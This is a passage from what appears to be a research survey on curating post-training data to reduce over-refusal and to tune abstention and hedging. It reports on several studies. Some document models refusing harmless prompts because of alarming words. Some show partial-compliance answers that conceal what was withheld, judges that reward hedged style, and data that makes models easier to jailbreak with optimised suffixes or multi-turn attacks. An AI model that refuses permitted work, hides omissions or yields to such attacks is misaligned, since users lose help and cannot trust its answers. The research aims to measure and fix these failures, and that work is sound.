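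Replacing the original refusal sentences with 15 differently worded ones raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 55% for Llama and from 49% to 63% for Mistral, but left it at 44% for Gemma. It also raised Mistral's compliance with harmful AdvBench requests from 1% to 10%. Deleting the refusal sentence worked better on both benchmarks.

In another experiment, only about 51 of the 256 safety responses contained a refusal sentence, and all of those answered prompts containing one particular word, such as "shoot". Llama then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its rate changed little for most of the other words. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to refuse in response to a single word. The evidence is weaker for "money". Llama's rate fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were paired with that word, but it also fell to 42% when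 they were paired with any of the other four. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

Part of the measured benefit may come from how the models phrase their responses. The judge that scored XSTest counted any response with a disclaimer as a refusal, even when an answer followed. A model trained to say "I'm sorry" may apologise and then help, which this judge would count as a refusal. For the Llama model trained on reasons, the share of responses counted as answers was 81% with a looser judge, 71% with the strict judge and 74% with human raters, so the strict judge was close to the human raters there. Kim and Kim don't report the looser judge's scores for the model trained on refusals, so the true gap between the two models could be smaller than 32 points.

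The experiment also isolates one cause in small datasets, and its results aren't the best a developer can achieve. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the XSTest prompts while complying with only 7% of the AdvBench requests and 4% of the MaliciousInstruct requests.

### Generating contrast examples at scale

Handwritten sets such as XSTest are too small to train on, and newer models have largely outgrown them. Eight models refused 12% of the XSTest prompts on average, but about 40% of the prompts in a newer test by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*. They generated about 16,000 prompts on 44 sensitive topics, from insults to the operation of dangerous machinery:

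1. A model extracts the people, places, objects and ideas from known harmful prompts, to give the new prompts varied subjects.
2. A generator writes a prompt that sounds unsafe but is harmless.
3. A discriminator judges whether the prompt really is unsafe and explains its verdict.
4. Four other models try to answer the prompt. It stays in the running only if at least one refuses.
5. An orchestrator makes the final check that the prompt is harmless and likely to draw refusals.

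If a prompt fails, the generator uses the discriminator's explanation to write another harmless prompt that looks more harmful. The refusal requirement makes FalseReject harder than XSTest by design, so the rise from 12% to 40% doesn't mean that models had become more cautious.

Each response says that the request could have a safe and an unsafe meaning, answers the safe one, warns about the unsafe one and closes with a summary. Zhang and colleagues chose this structure because many of the prompts are ambiguous. One asks where to put small trackers to follow someone's movements around an apartment complex, supposedly for a documentary about privacy, but a full answer would also help a stalker.

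FalseReject fine-tuned five base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from its own dataset. For Llama-3-8B, adding them raised the share of acceptable responses from 57.37% to 98.82% on FalseReject's own test and from 44.58% to 64.67% on the hard OR-Bench prompts. Scores on four tests with harmful requests stayed the same or rose slightly. The much smaller gain on OR-Bench better indicates how the training carries over to other prompts, because the FalseReject test shares its style with the training data.

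However, the scoring favours the response plan. A partial answer that avoids harmful content counts as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that answered everything this way would get a perfect score on both. A result with reasoning models suggests that the trained models did something similar. After training on general reasoning examples alone, Llama-3-8B responded acceptably to only 17.12% of the AdvBench requests. Adding FalseReject examples raised this to 100%, although those examples were meant to reduce refusals and their prompts were supposed to be harmless. The model had probably learned to give the same careful mixture of help and warning in response to anything that sounded dangerous.

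### Searching for prompts that models refuse

FalseReject's check only establishes whether any of four models refuses. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, instead search for the harmless prompts that a model refuses most confidently. GPT-4o rewrites a starting prompt in several ways, by adding a misleading context, sensitive words or extreme emotion. It gives a reason why each new prompt is harmless, and a second GPT-4o prompt checks that reason. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then writes *K* responses to each surviving prompt *x*, which determine its score:

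$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log \hat{p}(\text{refusal} \mid y_k) + \frac{\lambda}{T_k}\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)\right]$$

The first term is high when a separate classifier labels the response y<sub>k</sub> a refusal. The second is high when Llama gave its own response a high probability, averaged over the T<sub>k</sub> tokens, and λ sets the second term's weight. GPT-4o combines parts of the highest-scoring prompts into new ones, and the best candidate usually becomes the starting point for the next round. Occasionally the search moves to a lower-scoring prompt to avoid getting stuck on variations of one idea.

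It looks for prompts like a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode" with flavour at a party. Wu and colleagues examined which words drove the refusals and found that the models relied on such alarming words and neglected the context. Sanitised prompts lack these words, so the two kinds of example should complement each other.

GPT-4o also wrote responses for 3,000 of the prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on this data led to 29.85% fewer over-refusals than the next-best training set, and the reported reduction with DPO was 45.96%. When a system prompt told the model to refuse unsafe requests, the reductions were 14.31% with SFT and 40.04% with DPO. DPO's reduction shrank less, perhaps because its pairs can show the model the mistaken refusal as well as the right answer. Wu and colleagues report that the model remained as safe as before.

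### A generator, a guard and a judge

A later method gives two of these roles to models with opposing tendencies. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an easy harmless prompt, which a generator rewrites to sound riskier. A safety classifier, called the guard, then labels the prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. If the label is "safe", the prompt is too easy and the generator has to make it more alarming. Otherwise, a judge decides whether the prompt is really harmful. If it is, the judge explains why and the generator tries again.

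One run began with a request to draft a strongly worded message to a public figure. The generator turned this into a question about tracking an official's private schedule to protest wherever the official went. The guard labeled it unsafe, and the judge rejected it as stalking. The next version was a question about how to follow the official's upcoming public appearances. The guard labeled this controversial, the judge accepted it, and another model wrote an answer that recommends official websites and newsletters and warns against harassment.

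Li and colleagues combined 1,200 of these examples with 1,200 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. To check what each half contributed, they also took a Llama-3.1-8B model already fine-tuned on Alpaca and trained it on 2,400 examples of only one kind. The figures are averages over several tests.

| Training data (2,400 examples) | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
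|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Contrast examples only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Contrast examples halved refusals of harmless prompts but roughly doubled the rate of unsafe responses, which had been low. When used alone, they left the model much less safe.

The mixed set also did better overall than WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples that contains both harmful and contrast prompts. Training on all of WildJailbreak led to 10.8% unsafe responses and 28.5% refusals. But the two sets nearly tied on refusals only because of one of the five tests, FalseReject, whose method inspired the loop. On that test, the mixed set led to 10.5% refusals and WildJailbreak to 48.7%. Averaged over the other four, the mixed set did worse, at 32.0% against 23.5%. On XSTest it led to 34.8% refusals, compared with 6.4% for WildJailbreak. With a newer base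 model, Qwen3.5-9B, the mixed set was ahead even without FalseReject, although it still led to three times as many refusals on XSTest. So 2,400 well-chosen examples can replace a much larger set for some purposes, but the larger set was better at teaching models to answer harmless prompts that contain frightening words.

Models also copy the style of the responses they are trained on. When someone asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game, the Llama model gave some tips, then warned that it could not explain how to destroy a real city. The test counted this as an answer, but Kim and Kim's judge would have counted it as a refusal because it contains a disclaimer. Many players would also find the warning tiresome. A developer could avoid this by reserving warnings for ambiguous prompts and answering the rest plainly.

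All of these generators also push prompts towards the border of what is acceptable, where labelling mistakes are most likely. Li and colleagues instruct the judge to accept a prompt if there is any ambiguity. Only one professional reviewer checked a sample of 200, approving 91%. Harmless labels were also the less reliable kind in Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual data. A wrong label does less damage if the response leaves out the harmful part, as in safe-completion training.

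### Changing the prompts or the responses

None of these experiments changes both the prompts and the responses in a controlled way, and the tests and models differ too much to rank the two changes directly. Rewriting the responses doesn't require new prompts or judgements about which requests are harmless, and in Kim and Kim's experiments it lowered safety by at most a few points. But the alarming words still occur mostly in the harmful half of the data, and even with request-specific reasons, Llama failed to answer a fifth of the XSTest prompts.

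Contrast examples address that gap by showing the model that the same words can call for different responses. They take more work to make, can contain labelling errors, and appear to reduce safety more. Compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose by about 6.6 points with matched examples, and adding contrast examples to STAR-1 also made the trained models slightly less safe. Part of this loss may come from the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, which a developer can adjust by adding harmful examples until the balance is acceptable.

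For a developer who already has a refusal dataset, the easier first step is to replace the stock refusals with reasons that name the harmful act. They can then test the model on prompts that sound harmful and on ordinary requests about the same subjects, and write contrast examples for the kinds of wording it still refuses. The filing-cabinet experiment suggests keeping those examples very close to the harmful prompts, since most of the benefit disappeared when GPT-4o dropped a single detail.

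## What do quality filters and judges do to doubt and refusal?

Developers usually filter synthetic examples for quality before training, using keyword lists, reward models or LLM judges. These filters also change how often the assistant in the data expresses doubt or refuses, even when developers don't intend it. A keyword list may delete an honest "I don't know" along with a needless refusal, and a judge that scores cautious wording highly may leave the data full of uninformative hedges.

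### Deleting refusals by keyword

The simplest filter deletes every response that contains a phrase such as "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". Such responses enter a dataset when a developer collects another model's answers. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes the training mix for Tülu 2, a family of open models. The mix includes 30,000 GPT-4-written examples from a larger collection called OpenOrca. When von Recum and colleagues searched public datasets for refusals, they took 1,315 of their examples from OpenOrca.

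Some makers of public datasets reportedly remove refusals on purpose because they want models that, unlike the commercial ones, don't refuse. A developer may also remove them to prevent over-refusal, since Kim and Kim found that a stock opening sentence makes a model decline harmless requests more often.

But the wording of a refusal is a poor guide to the reason for it. Von Recum and colleagues illustrate their categories with sample answers. In 16 of these the assistant can't do what the user wants, and in nine it refuses because it shouldn't do what the user wants. The table shows how many contain each phrase.

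| Phrase | "Cannot" answers (16) | "Should not" refusals (9) |
|---|---|---|
| "As an AI" | 2 | 0 |
| "I cannot" | 6 | 0 |
| "I can't" | 0 | 9 |

A filter for "I cannot" would delete the answer that recommends a calculator for a long multiplication but keep every safety refusal, because those say "I can't". None of the answers contains the full phrase "As an AI language model". These answers are only illustrations, so the counts in real data would differ, but a keyword list would have the same problem. It could also delete good work, such as the translation of a letter that says "I cannot attend".

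The damage is easy to overlook because abstentions are a small part of most datasets. Let *a* be the share of examples that are legitimate abstentions, *r* the share of those that the filter deletes, and *f* the share of all other examples that it deletes. After filtering, the share of abstentions is

$$a' = \frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r) + (1-a)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 examples are legitimate abstentions, and a quality filter deletes 80% of them and 0.5% of everything else. The dataset shrinks by about 2%, but the share of abstentions falls from 2% to 0.4%. Changes on this scale can matter, since Bianchi and colleagues' models became less harmful even when refusals made up only about 0.5% of the training data.

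### What kinds of refusal do public datasets contain?

Von Recum and colleagues searched for refusals by meaning instead of by keyword. They started with some refusals they had found by hand and with a language model. They converted every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked those closest to the average of the known refusals. After a language model checked the best candidates, they repeated the search with the larger set. This method can find refusals with unusual wording, though it favours those that resemble the starting set.

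The resulting collection has 8,650 examples, more than half of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Of the 16 entries in the classification, 14 are grounds for refusing, one is "not a refusal", and one is an exception for translating or reformatting text that the user supplies.

| Ground for refusing | Example of a request |
|---|---|
| *Should not:* developer's instructions | The full text of a book, from a library assistant with orders not to give it |
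| *Should not:* law | Tips for shoplifting |
| *Should not:* dangerous information | How to create a dangerous virus |
| *Should not:* intellectual property | The lyrics of a song |
| *Should not:* privacy | A mayor's personal phone number |
| *Should not:* explicit or offensive content | A sex scene |
| *Cannot:* wrong medium | A drawing of a cat |
| *Cannot:* lack of skill | 987,654 × 123,456 |
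| *Cannot:* knowledge cutoff | The winner of the 2025 World Series |
| *Cannot:* unknown to anyone | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes |
| *Cannot:* absent from the training data | The exact model number of a laptop |
| *Cannot:* missing context | The nearest restaurant, with no location |
| *Cannot:* no personal identity | The assistant's favourite colour |
| *Cannot:* false premise | The name of the Pope of Maxvorstadt, a district of Munich |

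A curator may want to treat these grounds for refusal differently. A refusal to draw a cat is wrong for a model that can produce images, and a refusal to multiply is wrong for one that can use a calculator. The answer about Alexander's eyes stays right no matter how capable the model is. Deleting old refusals can therefore improve a dataset, but only if the curator knows the grounds for each one.

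Labelling the grounds was difficult. GPT-4o suggested labels for each of the 8,650 examples, and one of eight people checked them. In a harder test, four people independently labelled 501 examples chosen to be as varied as possible. All four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them. Each person's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

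Many of the disagreements arose because the refusals gave no reason. If an assistant says only "Sorry, I can't help with that", the labeller has to guess the reason from the request. Refusals that state their reasons are therefore easier to audit.

Automatic labelling was no more reliable. Mistral Large, the best of the language models tested in 2024, matched the majority label 52.1% of the time. A simple embedding-based classifier matched it 52.5% of the time and cost about half a cent per 1,000 examples, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't evaluate OpenAI's o1 because it often refused to classify the refusals. A cheap classifier may still be good enough to find groups of examples to check, but a curator shouldn't delete examples based on its labels alone.

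The collection also shows gaps in public data. It contained no refusals about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and few based on a developer's instructions, because most public datasets have no system prompts. The researchers collected refusals wherever they could find them, so the collection can't show how common each reason for refusal is overall. Measuring that would require several people to label a large random sample.

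### Do annotators and judges prefer hedged answers?

Many developers select examples with a reward model, which scores responses and usually learns to do so from people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Answers that opened by expressing certainty averaged 0.82, and those that opened by expressing uncertainty, such as "I think it's", averaged −1.86.

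Such models usually learn to treat the gap between two scores as a measure of how likely people are to prefer one response:

$$P(\text{plain preferred}) = \sigma(4.03 - (-1.86)) = \sigma(5.89) \approx 0.997$$

On this reading, the model would predict that a plain answer beats an uncertain one almost every time. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring answer to each question would discard nearly all the uncertain answers.

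The human choices used to train the reward model show a much weaker tendency. Across the four training datasets, uncertain wording appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people did not favour confident language in itself. It is hard to say how much people disliked the hedges themselves, because one of the datasets is synthetic and hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways.

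Training on image questions has produced the opposite tendency. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, examined VLFeedback, a set of image-related preference pairs rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 15%, the preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

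The two studies differ partly because they measure hedging differently. Zhou and colleagues report the share of texts with a hedge, while the figure of 1.48 is based on a count of every hedge, so one very cautious response can add several. Liang and colleagues also report the share of responses with at least one hedge, which allows a closer comparison.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
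|---|---|---|
| Task | Web answers, summaries and assistant replies | Questions about images |
| Source of the preferences | Mostly people | GPT-4V |
| Typical hedges | "I'm not sure", "maybe" | "appears to be", "suggesting" |
| Preferred texts with a hedge | 4.47% | 60.6% |
| Rejected texts with a hedge | 5.02% | 55.5% |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 1.09 |

The results still point in opposite directions, but they are much closer than 0.89 and 1.48. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the remaining gap. A capital city has one right name, so "I think" adds nothing for a reader who only wants the name. A photograph often leaves real doubt about what someone is doing, and "appears to be" is a normal way to describe it. The hedges also differ, since "suggesting" can introduce an inference from the picture without implying ignorance.

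The judge also makes a difference. Liang and colleagues labelled pairs from the same pool of responses by another method, based on features inside the model that respond to both pictures and text. If S<sub>T</sub> is the set of these features that a response activates and S<sub>V</sub> the set that the image activates, the score is

$$\text{Ground}(S_V, S_T) = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

A response that activates 40 of these features, 30 of which the image also activates, scores 0.75. With these labels, preferred responses had 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected ones. Training on these labels also reduced invented details more than training on an LLM judge's labels did, so the extra hedges evidently don't make a response accurate.

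Three newer judges showed a similar preference. Liang and colleagues rewrote 96 answers about images, changing statements such as "there is" to "there appears to be". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the rewrites 0.17 to 0.20 points higher, although the claims about the picture were the same. But each rewrite also added an opening phrase about the visual information and a sentence of filler, so the experiment shows that judges reward this style as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the hedges.

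A model can learn this hedging style from such judgements. After DPO on pairs labelled by an LLM judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced 2.3 times as many hedges on three tests. On one, the share of responses with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. Longer answers may explain part of the increase. Hedges are of little use to a reader if nearly every answer contains one.

Removing hedges can also do harm, because people are likely to trust a weak guess once "I'm not sure" is deleted. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

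### Which refusals do users and reward models prefer?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared full compliance with four ways of withholding what a user asked for: refusing flatly, refusing with a reason, offering a safer alternative, and giving general information without usable detail, which they call partial compliance. 480 people read requests with either a harmless or a malicious motive and rated the responses, giving 3,840 ratings.

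Of the four alternatives to full compliance, participants liked partial compliance best and flat refusal least. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities less than half as much as flat refusal did. The user's stated motive made little difference to the ratings. Participants rated full compliance highest even when playing someone with a malicious purpose, so user ratings can't replace a safety check.

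The researchers then scored the same five kinds of response with five reward models and GPT-4o. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusal styles, and several models ranked flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. Two reward models ranked full compliance first for requests that looked harmful, whatever the motive. A developer using one of these models to choose among candidate refusals could end up selecting the style that users like least, or no refusal at all.

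Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that the assistant is holding anything back. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice the refusal. OpenAI's safe completions also leave out operational detail, but a training response of that kind can say so openly. A curator who selects for user satisfaction should check that the filter doesn't favour responses that hide what was left out.

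### How stable are judges of hedging and refusal?

If a judge gives the same response different labels on different occasions, a filter based on it will keep or delete some examples by chance. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine commercial models as judges, having them label how much each response to a political prompt hedged and whether it refused. The researchers then repeated the request unchanged, added a random string that the judge was told to ignore, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments.

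Verdicts on hedging changed in at most 0.7% of cases, but verdicts on refusal changed in 6.8% to 11.8%. The responses were deliberately hard to classify. For example, a balanced answer to a request to evaluate the evidence for and against a political position may look like a partial refusal. Verdicts would probably change less often in clearer cases.

A stable verdict isn't necessarily correct. A judge that called every response a hedge would never change its verdict, and the study has no correct labels for hedging or refusal to check verdicts against. In its other tests, which do have correct labels, judges that changed their verdict after a scripted challenge moved away from the correct label 56% to 63% of the time. This makes asking a judge whether it is sure a poor way to catch its mistakes.

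Asking several different judges is a better way to find verdicts that may change under pressure than asking one judge repeatedly. Verdicts tended to change most on the examples where the nine models disagreed at the start. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for one model's inconsistency across repeated answers. A curator could accept the label when several judges agree and have a person read the other examples.

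### A filter that separates two kinds of refusal

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built a filter to keep abstentions and safety refusals apart. To compare what happens inside the model in each case, they wanted pairs of prompts that differ only in why a model should decline. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and its partner for the private number of a real person. These are test prompts without training responses, but a developer could use the same checks on training data.

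GPT-5 helped design 20 topics, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs from shared templates. A second pass rewrote prompts that gave the answer away with words such as "fictional" or "illegally". This left 600 candidates.

A set of fixed rules then removed 125 pairs, leaving 475. The rules rejected a pair if:

- both prompts named the same target, or the safety prompt named one that doesn't exist;
- either prompt lacked a clear reason to decline;
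- the prompts differed only in a few words at the beginning or end;
- the prompts were nearly identical, or very different in length.

Rules like these take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can't reliably detect whether a prompt sounds natural or whether a model would decline it. GPT-5 judged the remaining pairs on those points and on whether the two prompts in each pair made the same kind of request about the same thing. It marked 257 pairs "keep", 127 "revise" and 91 "drop".

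The researchers kept the first two groups, for a total of 384 pairs. A third of these still had faults that GPT-5 considered minor, and only 257 of the original 600, or 43%, had passed as written. A developer who wants to use the faulty pairs as training data should revise them and run the checks again before accepting them.

GPT-4o-mini next wrote a harmless, answerable version of each prompt. Automatic checks required at least half of the words to match, by a measure called Jaccard similarity:

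$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two prompts. "How can I find the phone number for Alder Vane?" and "How can I find the phone number for the Louvre?" share eight of their 11 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.73. Other checks tested whether a model could answer the new prompt from reliable knowledge, without local information. Only 269 sets of four prompts passed.

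The last stage kept the 213 sets in which six models declined both of the original prompts and answered both of the harmless ones. People reviewed 75 sets, and their agreement with the automatic checks, corrected for chance, was 0.82.

The last stage removes every set on which any of the six models behaves wrongly. That suits an analysis of how models refuse, but it would be a mistake for most training data, because a model has most to learn from the removed examples. *FalseReject* did the reverse, keeping harmless prompts only if at least one model refused them. A developer can reuse the checks that examine the examples themselves, but should be wary of requiring that existing models already respond correctly.

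### What to measure before and after filtering

To see how a filter affects doubt and refusal, a curator should count hedges, abstentions, corrected premises and safety refusals separately, before and after filtering. The dataset's size and average quality score show little about these changes. Where possible, the curator should also count refusals by reason, because the total can stay stable even when a whole category is lost.

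Someone should also read a random sample of the deleted examples. If 40 out of 200 are legitimate abstentions, the true share of all deleted examples is probably between about 14% and 26%, enough to show that the filter needs work. For questions of fact, the curator can decide which abstentions to restore by testing what the model being trained knows, much as Wei and colleagues did when they filtered their sycophancy data.

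A curator can test a judge by having it score right and wrong answers, each in two versions that differ only by a hedge such as "I'm not sure". A judge that rewards accuracy should lower the score of a right answer when a needless hedge is added and raise the score of a wrong one. If the hedge raises scores for both right and wrong answers, the judge is rewarding a cautious style, and if it lowers both, the judge is penalising doubt. For preference data, the curator should also compare hedges in chosen and rejected responses of similar length, counting both the total number of hedges and the share of responses with at least one.

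None of these studies compared a model trained on keyword-filtered data with one trained on the same data unfiltered, so the filter's effect on behaviour remains uncertain. A developer can run that comparison on a small model, using the same number of examples for each version. The tests should include answerable and unanswerable questions, harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If the filtered version answers more harmless requests but also gives more made-up answers to unanswerable questions, the filter has probably removed useful examples of abstention.

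## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced to particular training examples?

A filter based on an example's text can't reliably predict what a model will learn from it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how individual examples affect a trained model, so that they can find the ones that cause an unwanted behaviour and delete or correct them. This has had some success for compliance with harmful requests, but it failed for a form of sycophancy that a model learned from preference data containing almost no sycophantic responses.

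### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Retraining the model once per example would answer this directly but would cost far too much, so the formula relies on gradients from a single trained model. For a training example *z* and a numerical measure of behaviour *f*, the influence score is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

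The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how the example's loss changes with each of the model's parameters θ. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, and its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. ∇f lists how the behaviour changes with each parameter.

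Suppose a model has only two parameters, the example's gradient is (−0.3, 0.4), and the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second. Extra weight on the example then moves the parameters in the direction (0.3, −0.1). If ∇f is (2, 1), the score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so adding 0.01 to the example's weight should raise *f* by about 0.005. A negative score would mean that *f* should fall. For a real language model, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

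### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether such scores help change how often a model abstains. Their *f* was the average log-probability of 300 short abstentions, mostly in reply to questions that are unanswerable or rest on a false premise. They scored 64,000 SFT examples from Tülu 3, a public post-training collection, and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, each 2.5% of the data.

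In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In a bottom-ranked example, the user asks whether two musical names refer to similar music "or not something you know", and the assistant confidently compares them.

They fine-tuned each of four pretrained models on several versions of the data, restarting from the original model and keeping the examples in the same order each time. In some versions they deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight. In others they kept the prompts but replaced each response with one of 80 stock abstentions or one of 20 statements of willingness to help. The table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions after training with the stock abstentions.

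| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The better of the two selections raised abstention by 14 to 21 points, compared with 0 to 6 points for random examples. Rewriting the responses to express willingness lowered abstention in all four models, and rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. Deleting or upweighting examples had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the upweighting strength or the number of examples didn't help.

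Part of the reason is that deleting an example only removes its effect on the model, which is small when tens of thousands of other examples remain, while rewriting it also adds a new effect. If the old response pushed the model away from abstaining by one unit and the new one pushes it towards abstaining by five, deletion gains one unit and rewriting gains six. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence scores with the new responses, the scores rose sharply, and those of the bottom-ranked examples changed from negative to positive.

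The choice of prompts matters too. Many of the selected prompts involve questions that can't be answered, so adding an abstention there teaches the model to abstain on similar questions. Picking the prompts that most strongly activated the model's internal representation of unanswerability raised abstention much less, probably because many of those examples already contained an abstention.

However, precision fell in every case. For OLMo2-7B with the bottom-ranked examples, it fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. Together with the other scores, this implies that the model declined roughly 24% of the answerable questions, up from about 11%, and the share of all questions on which it correctly chose whether to answer or abstain stayed at 70%. Precision may have fallen because the stock abstentions replaced responses whether or not the question had an answer.

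The same experiment on safety refusals shows the effects of all four changes. The figures are safety scores for OLMo2-7B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The model trained on unchanged data scored 79.2%.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| Deleted | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Rewritten as refusals | 88.0% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
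| Rewritten as willingness to comply | 33.4% | 47.1% | 34.6% |

Influence scores were useful for strengthening refusals but made little difference when weakening them on this test, where rewriting random examples weakened them almost as much as rewriting the top-ranked ones. The choice of examples mattered more on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where the score fell from 84.1% to 41.6% with the top-ranked examples and to 63.1% with random ones.

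Stronger refusals also lowered the XSTest score from 51.6% to 25.2%, a drop that Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. But the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples to express willingness, so over-refusal can't be the whole explanation.

These results show where a new response will have the most effect, but deleting the original examples changed too little to show that they caused the model's behaviour.

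### Removing a fifth of the dataset

Deleting much more data can have a clearer effect. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that make a model easier to talk into giving harmful answers. They dropped the curvature term H and compared only gradients. An ordinary example gets a high score if training on it would move the parameters in much the same direction as training on a known unsafe response.

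To save computation, the researchers used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and only its last four layers. This let them process all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 collection in about an hour on eight graphics cards. They compared these examples with 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset and removed the 20% that matched most closely. In separate controls, they removed 20% at random or the 20% that an LLM judge rated least safe after reading the text.

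The table shows how often an attack got harmful answers. The attack appends to each harmful request a string of characters optimised to get such answers.

| Successful attacks | All data | Random removal | LLM judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

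Gradient filtering gave the lowest rate for every model. It also did best against a second attack, which spreads the harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, but the gains there were only 3 to 7 points. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts changed little, so the models hadn't just become more cautious.

Removing 20% of the data happens to suit the gradient method better than the judge. When the researchers varied the amount for Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best at 10%, with 35.0% of attacks succeeding, and the gradient method did best at 20%. At 40%, neither filter made the model safer than training on all the data. At 5%, the gradient method lowered the attack success rate by only three percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. This fits the weak effects Luo and colleagues saw when they deleted 2.5%.

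The removed examples would be hard to spot by reading. In one mathematics subset, the filter removed examples containing a Python error message at 1.71 times the subset's average rate. In another, it removed simple word problems more often than problems that set up equations. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers, which aren't always short, may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they tested only the filtered dataset as a whole, so any of these patterns may be incidental.

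The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets built to teach safety. For example, it removed a response that only apologised when asked about illegal pornography, but kept a refusal that offered a legal alternative. A curator using such a filter should therefore count refusals before and after filtering, as with any other quality filter.

### Finding pairs that teach unsafe compliance

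Gradient scores rank examples but don't explain what they teach. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They applied it to Dolci, the preference data for the open model Olmo 3, in four steps:

1. Record which features each chosen and rejected response activates.
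2. Group the pairs whose responses concern similar ideas, regardless of which response won.
3. Within each group, measure how much more often a feature appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset, since chosen responses may activate more features simply because they are longer.

A large result means the pairs in that group reward the idea more than the rest of the data does. One group rewarded complying with unsafe requests. The method also predicted which features would become more common in Llama-3.1-8B's responses after DPO, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. After DPO, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests, as did three other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

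Once they had found the problem, Bhalla and colleagues compared deleting such examples with *reward shaping*, which keeps them but lowers the reward for the unwanted idea:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

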